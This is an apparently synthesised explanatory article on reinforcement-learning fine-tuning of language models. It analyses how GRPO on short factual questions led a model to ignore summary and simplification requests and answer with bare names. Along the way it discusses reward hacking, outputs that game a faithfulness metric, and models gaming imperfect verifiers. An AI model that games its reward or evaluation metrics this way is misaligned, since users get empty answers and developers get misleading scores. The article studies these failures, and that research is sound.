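# Copying and ignored instructions in language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for text generation

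## What reinforcement learning rewards when a model writes from a passage

Much of what large language models write is based on a text the user supplies, such as a news article to summarise, a paragraph to simplify, or a passage that contains the answer to a question. Developers often use reinforcement learning to fine-tune models for this work. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the scoring procedure measures, which can differ a good deal from what the user wants.

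In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with answers of a few words. When they then gave it a passage about ballet and asked for the type and definition of the dance, it replied only "Ballet". The reply contains nothing false but omits the definition. A scoring rule that checks only for the right name would still give it full marks.

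### The three tasks

In summarisation, the model receives a document and writes a shorter text containing the most important information. In simplification, it paraphrases a text to make it easier to read while keeping the meaning. In long-form question answering, it uses a passage to explain the answer to a question in full sentences. Answers in CLAPNQ, a benchmark for this task, are typically two or three sentences long and based on a single passage.

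A good output in any of these tasks is supported by the passage, follows the instruction, uses full sentences and is useful to the reader. How much it can copy depends on the task. A decent summary of a news article can include a sentence copied whole from it. In simplification, copying a sentence fails because the sentence stays as hard to read as it was. In question answering, a quotation may help, but only if the reply covers everything the user asked for, which for the ballet question meant a type and a definition.

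An output is contextually faithful if the passage supports everything it states. A faithful output can still be false: if a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the faithful answer to a question about where it stands is Rome. A model that knows many facts can also be unfaithful. Si and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of one set of factual questions correctly without a passage, but only 47.5% when the passages contradicted common knowledge and the correct answer was the one in the passage. Gaps like this are the reason for training on faithfulness. But faithfulness alone cannot be the goal, because "Ballet" is a faithful reply.

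### From a sampled output to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the model as the policy, the source text plus everything written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A finished text drawn this way is called a sampled output, and the same prompt can yield many different ones.

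In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that developers supply. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these answers because the policy learns from its own samples, and the reward determines which of them become more likely. The standard update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage, a weight that reflects how much better the output scored than a baseline. The update makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

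Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes its point of comparison from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation.

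Suppose $G$ is 7, the value Si and colleagues chose, and a rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the seven outputs are right, the mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.58 and each wrong one about −0.63. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.45. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

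When the reward scores only the finished output, this formula gives every token in it the same advantage, whether or not that token affected the score. The formula also compares only the outputs the policy sampled, so it cannot reinforce a style of answer that doesn't appear in the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods for reasons like this. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

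The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{avg}_{i}\ \operatorname{avg}_{t}\ \big\{\min(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \tilde{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i)-\beta D_{i,t}\big\}\Big],$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

The prompt is $q$, token $t$ of output $i$ is $o_{i,t}$, and the tokens before it are $o_{i,<t}$. The inner average is over the tokens of one output, and the outer average is over the $G$ outputs in the group. The clipped ratio $\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, the version that generated the outputs is $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the one training started from.

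The ratio $\rho$ compares how likely a token is now with how likely it was at sampling. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage brings none once its ratio drops below 0.8. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so clipping can reduce a gain but not a loss. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit on the ratio averaged −0.39.

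The last term in the braces is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference model. For each token *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance, $D_{i,t}$, as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price, and both *DeepSeekMath* and Si and colleagues put it at 0.04. At that price the penalty is fairly weak. If training lifts a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the estimated distance is 0.64 and the cost about 0.03, next to an advantage that may well exceed 1. The penalty is also blind to quality: a shift towards careful explanation costs as much as an equal shift towards one-word replies. Some recent work leaves it out altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training models to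 use tools for mathematics.

Clipping keeps each update close to the model that generated the samples, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from where it was before reinforcement learning, so clipping can't replace it.

### PPO and DPO

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues. PPO uses a value function as its baseline for comparison. This is a second learned model that predicts how much reward a partly written output will earn. For language models, the value function is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO replaces it with the group's average reward. GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly into the objective, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each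 token.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, does without both sampling and a reward model during training. Developers collect pairs of outputs to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This raises the probability of the preferred output, relative to the reference model, above that of the rejected one. A flawed reward can still get in through the choice of pairs. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, build theirs by preferring whichever answer has more of its sentences accepted by an automatic checker, and any bias in the checker passes into the pairs.

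Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of algorithm is a separate issue from whether bad text gets high rewards. That seems right about the root of the problem, since all these methods move the policy towards whatever scores well. Pham and colleagues add, however, that the algorithm can make a flaw in the reward worse. GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

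### Where the reward comes from

The simplest reward to compute is a fixed rule, called a verifiable reward. For short answers the usual rule is exact match (EM), which gives 1 if the output equals a stored answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used only rules to train it, one for correct answers and one for format. They avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation. This holds for what the rule tests, since clever phrasing can't make a wrong number match, but the rule doesn't protect anything else, and an output of "Ballet" still matches a stored "ballet".

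A second source of reward is a learned preference model. People compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. Such a model can grade a whole essay, but even rare mistakes in a learned reward can badly distort what a policy learns. Pang and colleagues showed this with Sudoku grids, where validity is easy to check. They trained a classifier on a million examples, 500 of which were invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in the digit 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test examples. A policy trained against it ended around 85% of its grids in 7 and collected rewards above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid.

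The third kind of reward uses a faithfulness checker, a model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. In the version that Pham and colleagues study, an answer $y$ with sentences $y_1,\dots,y_n$ earns

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s,P)\ge\kappa\big],$$

where $g(y_s,P)$ is the checker's probability that the passages $P$ support sentence $y_s$, and $\kappa$ is a threshold of one half. The reward is simply the share of supported sentences. It needs no stored answer and works at any length, but it covers faithfulness and nothing else that makes an answer good.

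Rules work poorly for grading long outputs because a good answer can take many forms. Exact match against a stored definition of ballet would give 0 to nearly every good definition. A looser rule that accepts any text containing the word "ballet" would pass the word alone, or an essay full of errors. Si and colleagues describe checking long free-form answers by rule as an unresolved challenge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports the same limit for open-ended questions and describes a now common alternative, rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade each output. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended generation. The difficulty of grading long answers helps explain why developers would rather train on short questions and hope that the benefit carries over.

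### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A shortcut is a behaviour that earns high reward in training without the ability that developers meant to teach. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), where it refers to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to maximise it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, and call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never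 lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is whether training reaches policies that raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy ends up with lower true reward than a base policy. By this definition, a model whose summaries were poor before training and are equally poor afterwards has not hacked its reward, however much its proxy reward rose.

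"Ballet" is clearly a shortcut, but it is less clearly reward hacking. A bare phrase was the correct answer to the short training questions, so the rule rewarded it properly, and the failure appeared when the task changed. It counts as reward hacking only because Si and colleagues wanted faithful writing in general and used short answers as a proxy. Copying under a faithfulness checker is a clearer example because the reward is based on the long answers themselves and can rise while those answers get worse.

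### Copying and ignoring the instruction

"Ballet" also combines two faults that can occur separately, copying and ignoring the instruction. A model can copy and still follow the instruction, for example by answering a question fully in five sentences, all lifted from the passage. It can also ignore the instruction without copying, for example by replying "A stage art" to a request for a full explanation when those words appear nowhere in the passage. A remedy for one fault may not fix the other. Penalizing copied text does not discourage a terse paraphrase, and a model required to write full sentences can still lift them from the passage.

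The distinction also affects how copying is measured. Pham and colleagues use copy share, the fraction of an output's words that lie inside verbatim matches with the source, counting only matches of at least five words. This minimum makes sense for long answers, because any two texts on the same subject share names and short phrases. But a one-word output cannot contain a five-word match, so the copy share of "Ballet" is zero. Detecting this failure requires checking whether the output did what the user asked.

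## How training on short answers favours a bare phrase from the passage

The model that answered "Ballet" was trained with ordinary GRPO on 10,000 short factual questions. Si and colleagues generated the questions for CANOE, a training framework they released in May 2025 and published at the 2026 AAAI conference. They trained the "Ballet" model as a comparison for CANOE, which uses a more elaborate reward.

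### Building the questions

Wikidata, a public knowledge base, stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). Si and colleagues took their entities from the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023 and combined them with 41 relations, including capital, spouse, employer and record label. This gave them 30,762 triples to choose from.

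GPT-4o then wrote the text around each triple they used. One prompt asked it for a question about the tail entity that uses the head entity and the relation. Another asked for a description of the head entity, about 150 words long, and told GPT-4o to make sure that the tail entity appeared in it. The tail entity itself became the stored answer. The items come in four kinds (the Super Mario examples are illustrations):

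| Kind | Items | Construction | Example and stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | One triple, stated in the passage | Country of origin of Super Mario: "Japan" |
| Multi-hop | 2,000 | A chain of two to four triples; the question omits the entities in between | Home city of the company that developed Super Mario: "Kyoto" |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Up to three multi-hop passages in random order | The same question with unrelated passages mixed in: "Kyoto" |
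| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Any of the above, with a similar but wrong tail entity | The passage places the origin in South Korea: "South Korea" |

Such data are appealing because making them takes only some calls to GPT-4o and no human labelling, and a string comparison can check every answer. Half of the items are counterfactual, so an answer recalled from memory earns no reward. On the factual items, a model that has already learned where Super Mario comes from can earn the reward without using the passage.

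The counterfactual items seem to help. When Si and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full CANOE method but replaced these items with factual ones, average exact match on short tasks fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, and the share of long outputs that passed a faithfulness checker fell from 74.6% to 69.7%. Replacing the multi-hop or inconsistent items with straightforward ones also lowered the scores, though by less on the short tasks.

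The passages are varied and the items reward careful use of them, but every stored answer is short. Each of the 41 relations has a name or a short noun phrase as its value, and none leads to a question about why something happened or how it works.

### One update under exact match

Suppose the model samples seven answers to "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?" Three are "Japan", two are "Super Mario originated from Japan." and two name a wrong country. Si and colleagues use this question and both right answers to explain the difference between a short and a long answer. The counts are invented.

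Under exact match, the rewards average 3/7 (0.43), with a population standard deviation of 0.49. The table shows the resulting advantages next to those from a looser rule that accepts any output containing the stored answer.

| Output | Samples | Advantage, exact match | Advantage, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | 3 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| "Super Mario originated from Japan." | 2 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
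| A wrong country | 2 | −0.87 | −1.58 |

Exact match gives a correct full-sentence answer the same score as a wrong answer. The update therefore makes the sentence less likely, with the same weight as an answer that names the wrong country. The looser rule would raise the probability of the correct sentence and the correct bare phrase equally, which would remove the pressure against sentences without creating any in their favour.

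We can roughly estimate the effect of one training step by treating the three kinds of output as three options and changing the logit of each by its share of the samples times its advantage. The share of "Japan" then rises from 43% to 61%, while the correct sentence and the wrong countries each fall from 29% to 19%. The share of outputs that name the right country in any form still rises from 71% to 81%, so someone watching accuracy during training would see only an improvement.

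Full-sentence answers also get a more negative advantage as they become rarer. In a group of six "Japan" answers and one correct sentence, the sentence gets an advantage of −2.45. Once all seven samples are "Japan", only the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier mix of answers.

The group in this calculation is invented, but there is good evidence that exact match rejects many correct answers in practice. Before this training, 59.3% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to one set of factual questions contained the right entity, but only 11.4% matched exactly. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 61.4% and 0.8%. The prompt asked both models for just a few words. Some of the rejected answers with the right entity may have added only a stray word rather than a full sentence, but exact match gives them all zero.

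*SanSi* (2026) describes training with a reward that often treated an answer and the same answer with one extra word as equivalent, and so did not favour the shorter form. In one version, average answer length grew from 2.6 words to 5.5, and exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. The fall mostly reflected a change of form, since a grader judged 37.5% of the answers correct, against 37.0% before training. A typical longer answer was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the stored answer was "Dr. Socrates".

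The claim that the same mechanism shaped the ballet model is an inference. Confirming it would require counting the full-sentence answers among the samples at each stage of training. There may have been few from the start, because the training prompt already asked for short answers. If so, the reward had little to suppress on these questions, and the explanation depends more on what the data left unspecified.

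### Two rules with the same reward

Consider two rules that a model could follow after training:

- Do what the instruction asks, using the passage.
- Find the entity in the passage that fits the question, and output its name.

Both rules produce the stored answer and earn a reward of 1 on every item that Si and colleagues built. More items of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules, because they differ only on requests that the training set doesn't contain. For example, when asked for a summary, a model following the broader rule writes one, while a model following the narrower rule returns a name.

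Following the narrower rule still takes skill. A passage usually mentions several entities, and the multi-hop and inconsistent items penalise a model that simply outputs the most prominent one. A model that consistently earns the reward has learned to find information in a text, which is much of what its developers wanted. But the four kinds of item vary only how hard the answer is to find, not the form it takes. The counterfactual items may strengthen the habit of copying, since the made-up answer appears only in the passage. This is conjecture, and testing it would require training models using plain GRPO with and without those items and comparing their long outputs.

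Because both rules earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on its starting point and on how updates spread through its parameters. A developer might reasonably hope that an instruction-tuned model that could write summaries before reinforcement learning would still write them afterwards.

Work on inductive reasoning, where a model sees labelled examples and has to state the general rule behind them, gives some reason for doubt. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how models trained with verifiable rewards often list each example's label instead of stating the rule, which an imperfect checker accepts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) finds that the training signal can directly cause such shortcuts, and that they become more common as tasks get harder.

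The parallel is only partial, because a stricter check would reject a list of labels, but even a perfect check would accept "Japan" as an answer to the training question.

### An instruction that never varies

The passages and questions change from item to item, but the requested form of answer stays the same. In their plain GRPO run, Si and colleagues put the same instruction, called a system prompt, before every question, asking the model for a reasoning process and then telling it to "Present a concise response that directly answers the question". No training item called for a summary, a simpler version or a detailed explanation.

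A toy model shows why this matters. Let $z$ be 0 when a prompt asks for a short answer and 1 when it asks for a long one, and suppose that

$$P(\text{bare phrase}\mid z)=\sigma(a+bz),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $a$ is a general tendency towards bare phrases and $b$ is the effect of the instruction. Start with $a=0$ and $b=-5$. The model then gives a bare phrase half the time on short questions and less than 1% of the time when asked for a summary.

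Every training prompt has $z=0$, so $b$ drops out of the formula, its gradient is zero, and training changes only $a$. If training raises $a$ to 5, bare phrases make up 99% of the answers to short questions, as the reward favours. They also make up 50% of the replies to summary requests, although training included no summary requests.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. If $b$ started at $-10$, the same training would leave bare phrases below 1% on summaries. Whether the habit spreads in a real language model has to be measured, because the model has billions of parameters and nobody can read a single $b$ from them.

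Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The instruction in training always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the model solved 98% of puzzles. When they changed the instruction so that the digits 1 to 4 stood for the moves, it solved none. They then kept the new instruction but scored the answers by the old one, and success rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old words despite the new instruction. Training with different move names in each example largely fixed this.

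This comes close to directly demonstrating that a fixed instruction can lose its effect, but it concerns imitation of supplied answers. The same experiment's results for reinforcement learning were less alarming, because training under a fixed instruction did not eliminate the model's ability to follow a new one. After a brief supervised warm-up on worked solutions, Lin and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO under the fixed instruction and without a KL penalty. It solved 90% of puzzles with the original move names, 69% with digits and 55% with an arbitrary mix of symbols.

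Varying the instruction may not be enough if the reward doesn't depend on it. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model with GRPO-style updates on many prompt templates. Some templates called for reasoning inside special tags, others for an explicit check of the work. In one run, the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers read the samples and found that the model largely ignored the templates and fell back on free-form reasoning. When they added a reward for each template's format, the model followed the templates. In the toy model's terms, $b$ now appears in the formula, but a reward based only on the final answer gives the model no reason to treat the two cases differently.

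Together, these experiments make the constant instruction a plausible cause of the failure in summarisation and simplification, but neither tests it on those tasks. A direct test would hold the short questions and the exact-match reward fixed, vary only the instruction about form, and then ask for summaries. CANOE's remedy changes both the prompt and the reward, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

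The system prompt may also explain part of the result. Si and colleagues kept the training system prompt in place when they tested their full method. If they did the same with the plain GRPO model, each request for a summary came with an instruction to be concise and answer the question directly, and some of the brevity would come from following that instruction. This could not explain a one-word reply to a request for a type and a definition, but it could make the loss of ability look larger than it is. Running the same model without the system prompt would easily settle the question.

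### What the KL penalty leaves free

The KL penalty might seem to guard against all this. In GRPO, however, it is part of an average over training prompts and the outputs sampled for them. With $\mathcal{D}$ as the set of training prompts, it has the form

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only short questions, then by definition the sum does not reflect changes in how the model responds to summary requests.

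In the toy model, raising the share of bare phrases from 50% to 99% on short questions gives a KL divergence of 0.65, which incurs a penalty of 0.03 at the coefficient of 0.04 that Si and colleagues used. Raising the share from under 1% to 50% on summaries gives a divergence of 1.81, nearly three times as much, but incurs no penalty.

The penalty can still protect other prompts indirectly. Both changes in the toy model come from the same parameter $a$, so a penalty heavy enough to keep $a$ low on short questions would also limit the damage to summaries, but only by limiting the training itself.

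Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best evidence for this indirect link in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned models on new tasks by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten elsewhere. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning produced smaller divergences and less forgetting, even without an explicit KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than GRPO.

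These results count against any claim that training on one narrow task must ruin a model for others, but they don't show that a KL penalty would have saved the ballet model. A correlation across training runs can have exceptions, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have a mechanism to explain it. They also measured forgetting on standard benchmarks, many of which use multiple-choice questions or short answers, so a model could do well on them even if it had stopped writing summaries.

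Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found such hidden losses in models that handle both images and text. They trained each model on a single subject and tested it on ten other benchmarks. Even with a KL penalty on the training prompts, one Qwen model lost 36.0% of its starting score on the worst of the ten, and a Gemma model lost 52.7%. Averages over all the benchmarks hid these drops because other scores rose.

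Their own method measures drift on sequences of random tokens instead of on the training prompts. Across nine combinations of subject and model size, it kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1%. The method also uses a different measure of distance, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the choice of prompts, but the result fits the idea that a penalty protects best when it covers inputs beyond the training task.

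This is limited evidence about summarisation because the KL coefficients that Kumar and colleagues tried were 0.01 or lower, weaker than the 0.04 used to train the ballet model, and they report far less forgetting in text-only models. Applying the penalty to long-form prompts also does not guarantee good writing. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a model trained on long-form questions with a faithfulness reward and a KL penalty refused more often and wrote emptier answers.

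## What the trained models produced when asked for summaries, simplifications and explanations

For comparison, Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain GRPO. The trained model answered short questions much better than the original but wrote much worse long answers. The table compares these two models with a third, trained on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning. All scores are percentages.

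| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Short answers: exact match | Short answers: accuracy | Long answers: FaithScore | Long answers: QualityScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.2 | 52.0 | 63.9 | not reported |
| Plain GRPO | 60.5 | 66.6 | N/A | 23.5 |

FaithScore is the share of long answers that pass a faithfulness checker, and QualityScore is based on GPT-4o's ratings of the writing. The averages for supervised fine-tuning are calculated from the scores Si and colleagues give for each test set. They report the averages in the other two rows themselves.

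### What improved

The two short-answer scores, exact match and accuracy, are each an average of five results. ConFiQA and CNQ pair questions with passages that contradict common knowledge, while FiQA uses the ConFiQA questions with factual passages. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test with counterfactual passages. FollowRAG combines four sets of open-domain questions whose retrieved passages are often noisy and sometimes lack the answer. Accuracy is looser than exact match because the output only has to contain the stored answer. FaithEval has only an accuracy figure, which counts towards both averages.

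The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of outputs that contained the right answer along with other words. It shrank from 15.6 points before training to 6.1 after plain GRPO. Exact match rose by 24.2 points, of which 9.5 came from leaving out extra words. The other 14.7 points, the rise in accuracy, look like a real improvement in finding answers, because a short output is less likely than a long one to contain the right name by accident.

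Some of this improvement may be limited to questions like those in training. Si and colleagues took their 41 relations and their way of choosing entities from the researchers who built ConFiQA and FiQA. For the plain GRPO model, Si and colleagues report only overall averages, so it is unclear how much it gained on the messier passages in FollowRAG.

### Three outputs

For the long-form tests, Si and colleagues used three existing datasets. XSum consists of about 220,000 BBC articles for summarisation, and they took the first 1,000 from its test set. They sampled another 1,000 texts from WikiLarge, a simplification dataset. For long-form question answering they used 600 questions from CLAPNQ, each with its passage. They published one output of the plain GRPO model for each task:

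| Task | Passage | Request | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | An article about a struggling comedy club and the business of stand-up | Provide a summary | "Comedy clubs." |
| Simplification | Two sentences about the first Pokémon games | Simplify the text | "Pocket Monsters Red and Green." |
| Long-form question answering | A passage about the history of ballet | Give the type and definition of the dance | "Ballet." |

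Each of these outputs only names the subject of the passage, or something prominent in it, and none contains a verb. The Pokémon passage explains that the first games appeared in Japan, that they sold well enough for an enhanced blue version to follow, and that the developers reworked this version for release abroad, but the output includes none of this. The model trained with the full CANOE method fit most of it into one sentence, so the passage wasn't too hard to simplify.

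Si and colleagues describe the failure as copying spans of text from the passage. They print only one of the three passages, the one about Pokémon, and the description fits that example loosely at best. The longest run of words that the output shares with the passage is "Red and Green", from "Pokémon Red and Green". The output also contains "Pocket Monsters", which appears nowhere in the passage. This is the original Japanese name of the series, so it probably came from the model's training data.

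The other two outputs probably do appear in their passages, since the full method's answers to the same requests use the words "ballet" and "comedy clubs" repeatedly. But almost any answer about ballet would contain the word "ballet", so this overlap is weak evidence of copying. Naming seems a more accurate description than copying. It also fits the narrower of the two rules that would have earned full reward in training, which was to find the right entity and output its name. A summary request doesn't call for an entity, and the model seems to have supplied the topic instead.

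The difference affects the choice of remedy. A penalty on long verbatim matches would not apply to any of the three outputs, because none contains a match longer than three words.

Three examples are too few to tell how common the failure is. Si and colleagues write that the trained models "tend to" answer this way and that they saw the same pattern in early experiments. They don't report how many of the 2,600 outputs were fragments, how long the outputs were or what their copy share was. Pham and colleagues measured length and copy share in their GRPO runs, but those runs used a different reward. The QualityScore is the only number in the CANOE comparison that describes the long outputs as a group.

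### Why the faithfulness score broke down

FaithScore uses MiniCheck, a faithfulness checker that Si and colleagues chose because they consider it better than GPT-4o at this job. An output fails if it contains even one statement that can't be inferred from the passage. For $N$ outputs, where output $j$ contains $n_j$ statements, the score is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \prod_{s=1}^{n_j} c_{j,s},$$

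where $c_{j,s}$ is 1 if the passage supports statement $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of five scores no better than one with five. The reward that Pham and colleagues study is more lenient, since it averages over sentences and would give the first summary 0.8.

This all-or-nothing rule favours short outputs. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, then 95% of outputs with one statement pass, but only 77% of those with five and 60% of those with ten. A model could raise its FaithScore considerably by writing less, without getting any better at sticking to the passage.

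The extreme case is a fragment such as "Comedy clubs", which asserts nothing and so is neither supported nor unsupported by the passage. If we count it as containing no statements, the product is empty and equals 1, so the output passes. In practice, MiniCheck classifies any text it receives, and it may well classify a phrase taken from the passage as supported. Si and colleagues report N/A because, they say, a false generation pattern "hacks this metric". This suggests that the raw score was misleadingly high, but they don't give it.

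They were right not to treat that score as a measure of faithfulness, but without it there is no evidence on whether plain GRPO made the model's long answers more or less faithful. The gains on counterfactual short questions don't provide that evidence, because a model may reliably take a name from the passage and still make things up when it writes a paragraph.

### What the quality score measures

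For the QualityScore, Si and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each long output twice with a whole number from 1 to 5, then averaged the results. The prompts name two criteria, readability (the text is clear and easy to understand) and coherence (it is logical and orderly).

None of the prompts includes an instruction to check whether the output did what the user requested. The summarisation prompt doesn't mention covering the main points, and the simplification prompt doesn't mention keeping the meaning or using easier words than the original. GPT-4o receives the source text for both of these tasks, but for question answering it receives only the question and the answer, so it can't check the answer against the passage.

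The output "Ballet" is clear and easy to understand, so it should score well if the criteria are applied literally. The low average suggests that GPT-4o gave such outputs low scores anyway, perhaps because a single word can hardly be well organised, or because the prompts present the criteria as factors to include and leave room for others. The score therefore probably reflects the collapse into fragments, but only indirectly. It would be much less sensitive to a fluent answer that ignored the request.

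An off-the-shelf Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote XSum summaries that scored 90.3 for quality, but only 20.2% of them passed the faithfulness check.

Si and colleagues don't explain how they turned ratings from 1 to 5 into percentages. There are two obvious ways to do it, and they lead to different readings of the same result:

| Conversion | Lowest possible score | Average rating before training (64.3) | Average rating after plain GRPO (23.5) |
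|---|---|---|---|
| Rating × 20 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| (Rating − 1) × 25 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

If the scores are ratings multiplied by 20, the model's performance collapsed almost completely. The average score of 23.5 would then be an average rating of about 1.2, which requires more than 80% of the ratings, with the three tasks weighted equally, to be the minimum of 1. The model would also have done badly on every task. No task can score below 20 under this conversion, so with an average of 23.5 across the three, none can score above 30.5.

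The second conversion allows a milder interpretation. Most outputs could have received a 2, and the models could have done fairly well on one task while failing at the other two. The percentages could also be shares of outputs rated above some cut-off, in which case about a quarter of the outputs were still acceptable. No reported quality score is below 20, which fits the first conversion but doesn't prove it.

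Under either conversion in the table, the average rating fell by at least 1.6 points on a scale that spans only 4. That is too much to be noise in GPT-4o's ratings, so it is safe to conclude that long outputs got much worse, but not that nearly all of them became fragments.

Before training, the Llama model scored 70.9 on XSum and 82.9 on WikiLarge, but only 39.2 on CLAPNQ. Its CLAPNQ score could therefore have fallen by at most 39.2 points, so summarisation (XSum) and simplification (WikiLarge) together must account for at least 68% of the total fall.

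A low score on CLAPNQ isn't good evidence that a model has stopped following instructions. The starting score was already low, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored even lower, at 30.1, without any of this training. The prompt for that task told the baseline models only to refer to the passages and answer the question, so a brief answer was not necessarily disobedient. The other two tasks are a better test because their prompts explicitly ask for a summary or a simplified text.

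Si and colleagues did include instruction following in one evaluation. Three PhD students compared 90 pairs of long outputs from the full CANOE model and the original Llama for readability, faithfulness, naturalness and helpfulness, which included following the user's instructions. They did not rate the plain GRPO model.

### The instruction to be concise

The plain GRPO model's system prompt contains an instruction to be concise, which could account for part of the fall in quality. The full method's system prompt includes an instruction to write a long answer in complete sentences, and Si and colleagues scored that answer on the long-form tasks.

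The researchers tested the full method with its training system prompt but gave the baseline models only the passage and the request. They don't say which setup they used for the plain GRPO model.

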